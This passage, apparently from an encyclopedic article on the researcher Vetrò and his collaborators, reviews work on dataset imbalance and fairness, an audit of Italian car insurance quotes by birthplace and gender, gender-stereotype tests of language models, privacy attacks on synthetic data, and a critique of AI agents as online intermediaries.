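The two sets of results can both be right about correlation. Groups that are rare in a dataset may also be the ones with unreliable labels, in which case imbalance would be a useful warning sign without causing the harm. But Vetrò's argument depends on imbalance causing harm, as poor data quality does in SQuaRE, and the results conflict on this point. Both teams used the census income data and found a gap of 0.08 between men and women in the true positive rate. Removing 80% of the women from training lowered the Imbalance Ratio from about 0.47 to 0.09, well into the range that Vetrò and his co-authors consider high risk, but the gap rose by only 0.01.

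The newer study compares only two groups at a time, whereas many of the attributes in the 2021 study had five or more classes. Its test records are "unbiased" only in the sense that they are a random sample of the original data. If courts or employers had already treated a group unfairly when those data were collected, the test would count the unfair outcomes as correct.

Ceccon and colleagues also warn against using their results as an excuse to leave people out of datasets. They recommend saving scarce records of disadvantaged groups for testing, where small numbers make any measurement unreliable. A low balance measure could indicate that a test set has too few people from a group to tell how the software treats them. A high one offers little reassurance, because changing the labels of all the high-earning women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.55 without changing the numbers of men and women.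 All four measures of balance between them would therefore have stayed the same.

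## Auditing systems in use, teaching and speaking in public

Researchers need the data behind a system to calculate a balance measure, and companies seldom publish that data. An algorithmic audit requires only access to the system. The auditor submits invented cases, changes one detail at a time and compares the results. An audit also avoids the dispute over whether imbalance causes harm, because the auditor measures unequal treatment directly.

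### Car insurance quotes

In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) audited a website that compares car insurance quotes in Italy. Of the people who took out car or motorcycle insurance there in 2022, 54% consulted a comparison site. A 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice bars insurers from using gender to set prices, and a European directive forbids surcharges for nationality. A surcharge for foreign birth affects many of the same people as one for nationality, although someone born in Morocco may be an Italian citizen.

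The researchers described each driver by ten features: gender, place of birth, age, city of residence, marital status, education, profession, type of car, distance driven per year and risk class, which reflects past claims. They chose two to five values for each feature and requested quotes for all 7,680 combinations. This took two weeks in January 2024, at about 700 requests a day. The site blocked automatic collection, so they entered some profiles by hand.

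They isolated the effect of birthplace by pairing profiles that were otherwise identical and subtracting one price from the other. Because prices can also change for unrelated reasons, such as an insurer updating its rates, the researchers sent the requests in random order and repeated some of them exactly. The repeated requests produced prices within €5 of each other 98% of the time, so a larger gap between paired profiles usually comes from the feature that differs.

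The table shows how much more the first group paid than the second. Rondina and colleagues looked at both the cheapest quote and the average of the five cheapest.

| Comparison | Cheapest quote, median gap | Five cheapest, median gap | Five cheapest, mean gap | Five cheapest, pairs within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | €0 | €0 | €4 | 78% |
| Born in Rome and Milan | €8 | €2 | €4 | 71% |
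| Born in Naples and Milan | €29 | €113 | €128 | 4% |
| Born in China and Milan | €103 | €128 | €200 | 4% |
| Born in Morocco and Milan | €125 | €252 | €371 | 0% |
| Identical requests | €0 | €0 | €10 | 98% |

Rondina and colleagues put the average surcharge for drivers born in Morocco at €200 in their text, but their table shows €371 for Morocco and €200 for China. They probably copied the figure from the wrong row.

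Neither sex consistently paid more, but the prices for women and men differed by over €5 in 22% of pairs, compared with 2% of identical requests. In one pair in twenty, the woman's price was at least €128 higher. Some insurers therefore still seem to use gender to set prices, despite the 2011 ruling.

Drivers without any qualification paid a median of €99 more than drivers with a master's degree, again for the five cheapest quotes. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education may serve as a proxy for age, since younger drivers have more accidents. This explanation doesn't fit their study design well, because the two drivers in each pair were the same age.

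The audit updates one published in 2021 by Alessandro Fabris and colleagues. Fabris and two of his earlier co-authors worked on both. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the first team collected quotes from nine companies in 2020, using about 2,000 driver profiles. They found that drivers born in Laos paid up to €1,000 more than similar drivers born in Milan. The new team received quotes from six companies and added marital status, education and profession. They also replaced Romania, Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, the countries of origin of Italy's largest African and Asian communities. Together, the audits show that the penalty for foreign birth persisted, but not whether it grew or shrank.

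The number of offers varied more clearly. In the first audit, young drivers, residents of Naples and drivers in the worst risk class received fewer offers. In the second, the pattern depended on the company. One company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco, and another made offers only to drivers in the worst risk class.

These results come from a single website and weight every combination of features equally, so a widowed 25-year-old counts as much as a married 32-year-old. The averages show how prices change when one feature changes, not what immigrants in Italy typically pay. Insurers might argue that some groups cost more to insure, and the researchers had no claims data to check this.

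### Gender in language models

An auditor can test a language model in the same way, by changing one word and comparing the answers. Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) did this in Italian in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*. In one of their sentences, a manager and an assistant talk on the phone because "she" was late for the morning shift. The sentence doesn't make clear who was late, but the model has to identify the person.

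Most Italian job titles reveal a person's sex, so the researchers chose three pairs of titles that were as neutral as possible, each with a senior and a junior job. They combined these with five sentences, both pronouns and both orders of the two jobs. They ran each of the 60 resulting prompts 30 times on both OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Google's gemini-1.5-flash, which gave 3,600 answers. The table shows how often each model named the senior person.

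| Jobs | OpenAI, "he" | OpenAI, "she" | Google, "he" | Google, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and assistant | 94% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| Principal and teacher | 32% | 7% | 36% | 0% |
| Chef and sous-chef | 62% | 11% | 54% | 7% |

The gaps between the figures for "he" and "she" are too large and too consistent to be chance, so the pronoun made a difference. The prompts asked for a short answer to discourage the models from evading the question, so the results don't show how often a model would point out the ambiguity if it had more room. Giachino and colleagues also did not test the sentences on people, who may make similar assumptions.

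In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a task closer to hiring. They invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, and balanced the two groups for age, experience and field of work. They asked ChatGPT three times for each candidate to suggest a job and an industry and to describe the person in three adjectives.

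The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly between women and men (p = 0.27 and p = 0.38), but the adjectives did (p = 0.002). Words about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic", appeared 27 times for women and 11 times for men. Words about leadership, such as "ambitious", appeared 13 times for women and 25 times for men.

With 36 answers for each sex, the study could detect only a large difference in the suggested jobs, so a smaller one may exist. The result for adjectives is probably less certain than the p-value implies, because the test treats every adjective as a separate observation even though GPT-5 produced them in threes and described each candidate three times.

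Ullasci and colleagues go further than recommending better models and question whether anyone should use these tools in recruitment. They answer the objection that human recruiters are biased too by arguing that human bias is individual and someone is clearly responsible for it, while an automated system can repeat the same bias on a large scale. This fits Vetrò's earlier preference for leaving responsibility with people. The point about scale is good, but recruiters in the same company or profession can also share a bias. The study also did not test whether the adjectives would affect who gets a job.

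### Synthetic data and documentation

Organisations that cannot share personal records sometimes release synthetic ones instead. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could work out whose records a generator had been trained on. Such a discovery can be harmful in itself. If a dataset covers only patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person is in it also learns the diagnosis.

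The simplest attack measures the distance between a person's real record and the nearest synthetic one. A very short distance suggests that the generator learned from that record and partly reproduced it. Fantino and colleagues tried this and three more elaborate attacks on four generators. They used census data on income, the COMPAS records and German credit data, and randomly split each dataset 30 times into training and held-out records. They scored each attack from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

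Attacks on Mixup, which blends pairs of real records, scored up to 0.8 on the credit data. Attacks on the other three generators, all neural networks, stayed below 0.6. But Mixup's data were the most useful, because a model trained on them predicted outcomes almost as well as one trained on real records. The researchers concluded that two of the neural networks, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+, offered the best compromise, although both lost noticeable accuracy on the credit data. The newer attacks generally did no better than the simplest one.

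Many organisations don't run attacks and rely instead on privacy metrics, which measure how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. The researchers compared three of these metrics with the results of their attacks. The metrics generally rose with the success of the attacks, but on the COMPAS data two of them indicated a high risk for the fourth generator, TVAE, even though the attacks on it had mostly failed. TVAE had covered only part of the range of real records, which apparently distorted the metrics.

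The low attack scores are averages, so a few people with unusual records could still be easy to identify. Fantino and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the risk to particular groups. They also left out attacks in which the attacker trains a copy of the generator, because these need a lot of computing power.

Vetrò and Rondina have also worked on how people document datasets. In 2023, they and De Martin published an empirical study of how complete dataset documentation is in public machine learning repositories. Their 2025 paper on Extended Data Briefs, written with Fabris and others, appeared in the *ACM Journal of Data and Information Quality*, whose editorial board Vetrò joined that year.

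The entry for the insurance quotes in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* records who collected them and why, how many profiles there are, and which features are sensitive. Judging by its full title, *Bridging Data Measurement and Ethical Challenges with Extended Data Briefs*, the 2025 paper adds measurements and ethical issues to short dataset descriptions like this one. That would make it a successor to the 2019 data label, which also combined the two.

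### Software engineering and teaching

Vetrò has continued his older research alongside the audits. In 2024 he, Torchiano and two colleagues published a study of technical debt in an industrial project. They examined the prevalence of problems reported by the static analysis tool SonarQube and the time developers actually took to fix them. Repair time is the principal of the debt, which the staff at Kali Software had found hard to estimate a decade earlier.

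The titles of Vetrò's 2026 papers with Fantino on generating code comments refer to "data differences", apparently the changes that code makes to data when it runs. This information could help because a program's effect on data isn't always obvious from its code.

His teaching covers a similar range. He has helped teach Software Engineering II every year since 2019/20, and has been in charge of Software Design and Architecture since 2025/26. He has also taught Data Ethics and Data Protection in most years since 2019/20, and was in charge of it in 2022/23. The Nexa Center says the course aims to make students more aware of the role of data experts in society. In 2022/23 and 2023/24 he helped teach Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which covers the principles of responsible development and the social forces that shape the technology. The courses that Politecnico di Torino lists for him in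 2026/27 are all on software, information systems or empirical research methods.

Outside the Politecnico's degrees, he has taught future journalists in a master's programme at the University of Turin. He also taught a module in an executive course on digital policy that the LUISS School of Government ran with Facebook.

### Public positions

In May 2018 Vetrò, Mattia Plazio and Francesco Ruggiero published "Our data in the hands of companies: why democracy is at risk" (title translated from Italian) in the Italian online publication *Agenda Digitale*. In 2025 Vetrò was an external expert for the International Labour Organization at its annual conference in Geneva, on how automated systems affect digital platform workers' access to work and their working conditions. Politecnico di Torino records the role but not what he advised.

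He later returned to the power of technology companies. In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) describe five stages in what stands between people and the things they look for online. The first is the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Search engines, social media and "super apps" such as WeChat followed, and the latest stage is AI agents. They use the term broadly, for chatbots and search tools that write answers as well as for software that can book or buy something on a person's behalf.

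The telecommunications company TIM funded the project and employs two of the five authors. Rondina and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the study's design or writing, yet they credit all five authors with developing the ideas and editing the text. TIM's interest is most direct in the part on telecommunications networks, but the authors still criticise an idea popular in the industry there. They warn that networks able to adapt to each user's behaviour would be indistinguishable from surveillance.

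They count a stage as new in kind if it has at least one important feature that no earlier stage had. All five stages pass this test, so it does little to set agents apart. Their stronger argument is based on two changes. A language model writes new text that may not match any source, whereas a search engine finds existing pages. An agent can also make the final choice, which the user made at every earlier stage.

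Rondina and colleagues then ask who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge the systems use, and who represents the people affected. They answer that a few American and Chinese companies gain the most and make the decisions, while writers, volunteer communities and the workers who label data receive little credit or pay. They cite a June 2026 US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models as an example of control over access. They want public-interest oversight of these systems, and recognition and payment for the people whose work goes into them.

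Their evidence includes a fall of about 30% in traffic from Google's search results to 2,500 websites in the year to November 2025. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate AI's effect from other causes. Most of their evidence concerns chatbots and AI search summaries, not agents that carry out tasks. They deliberately focus on harms and do not weigh them against the benefits.

The most serious objection Rondina and colleagues consider is that power may not stay so concentrated. People can download some models and run them on their own computers, and open standards make it easier for small companies to offer agents. The researchers reply that this changes who stands between the user and the source, but not whether anyone does. This reply supports their claim that agents are a new kind of intermediary better than it supports their claim about power, because a few companies would have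 much less control if many people ran their own agents. They say that how far this will happen is an empirical question their article cannot settle.
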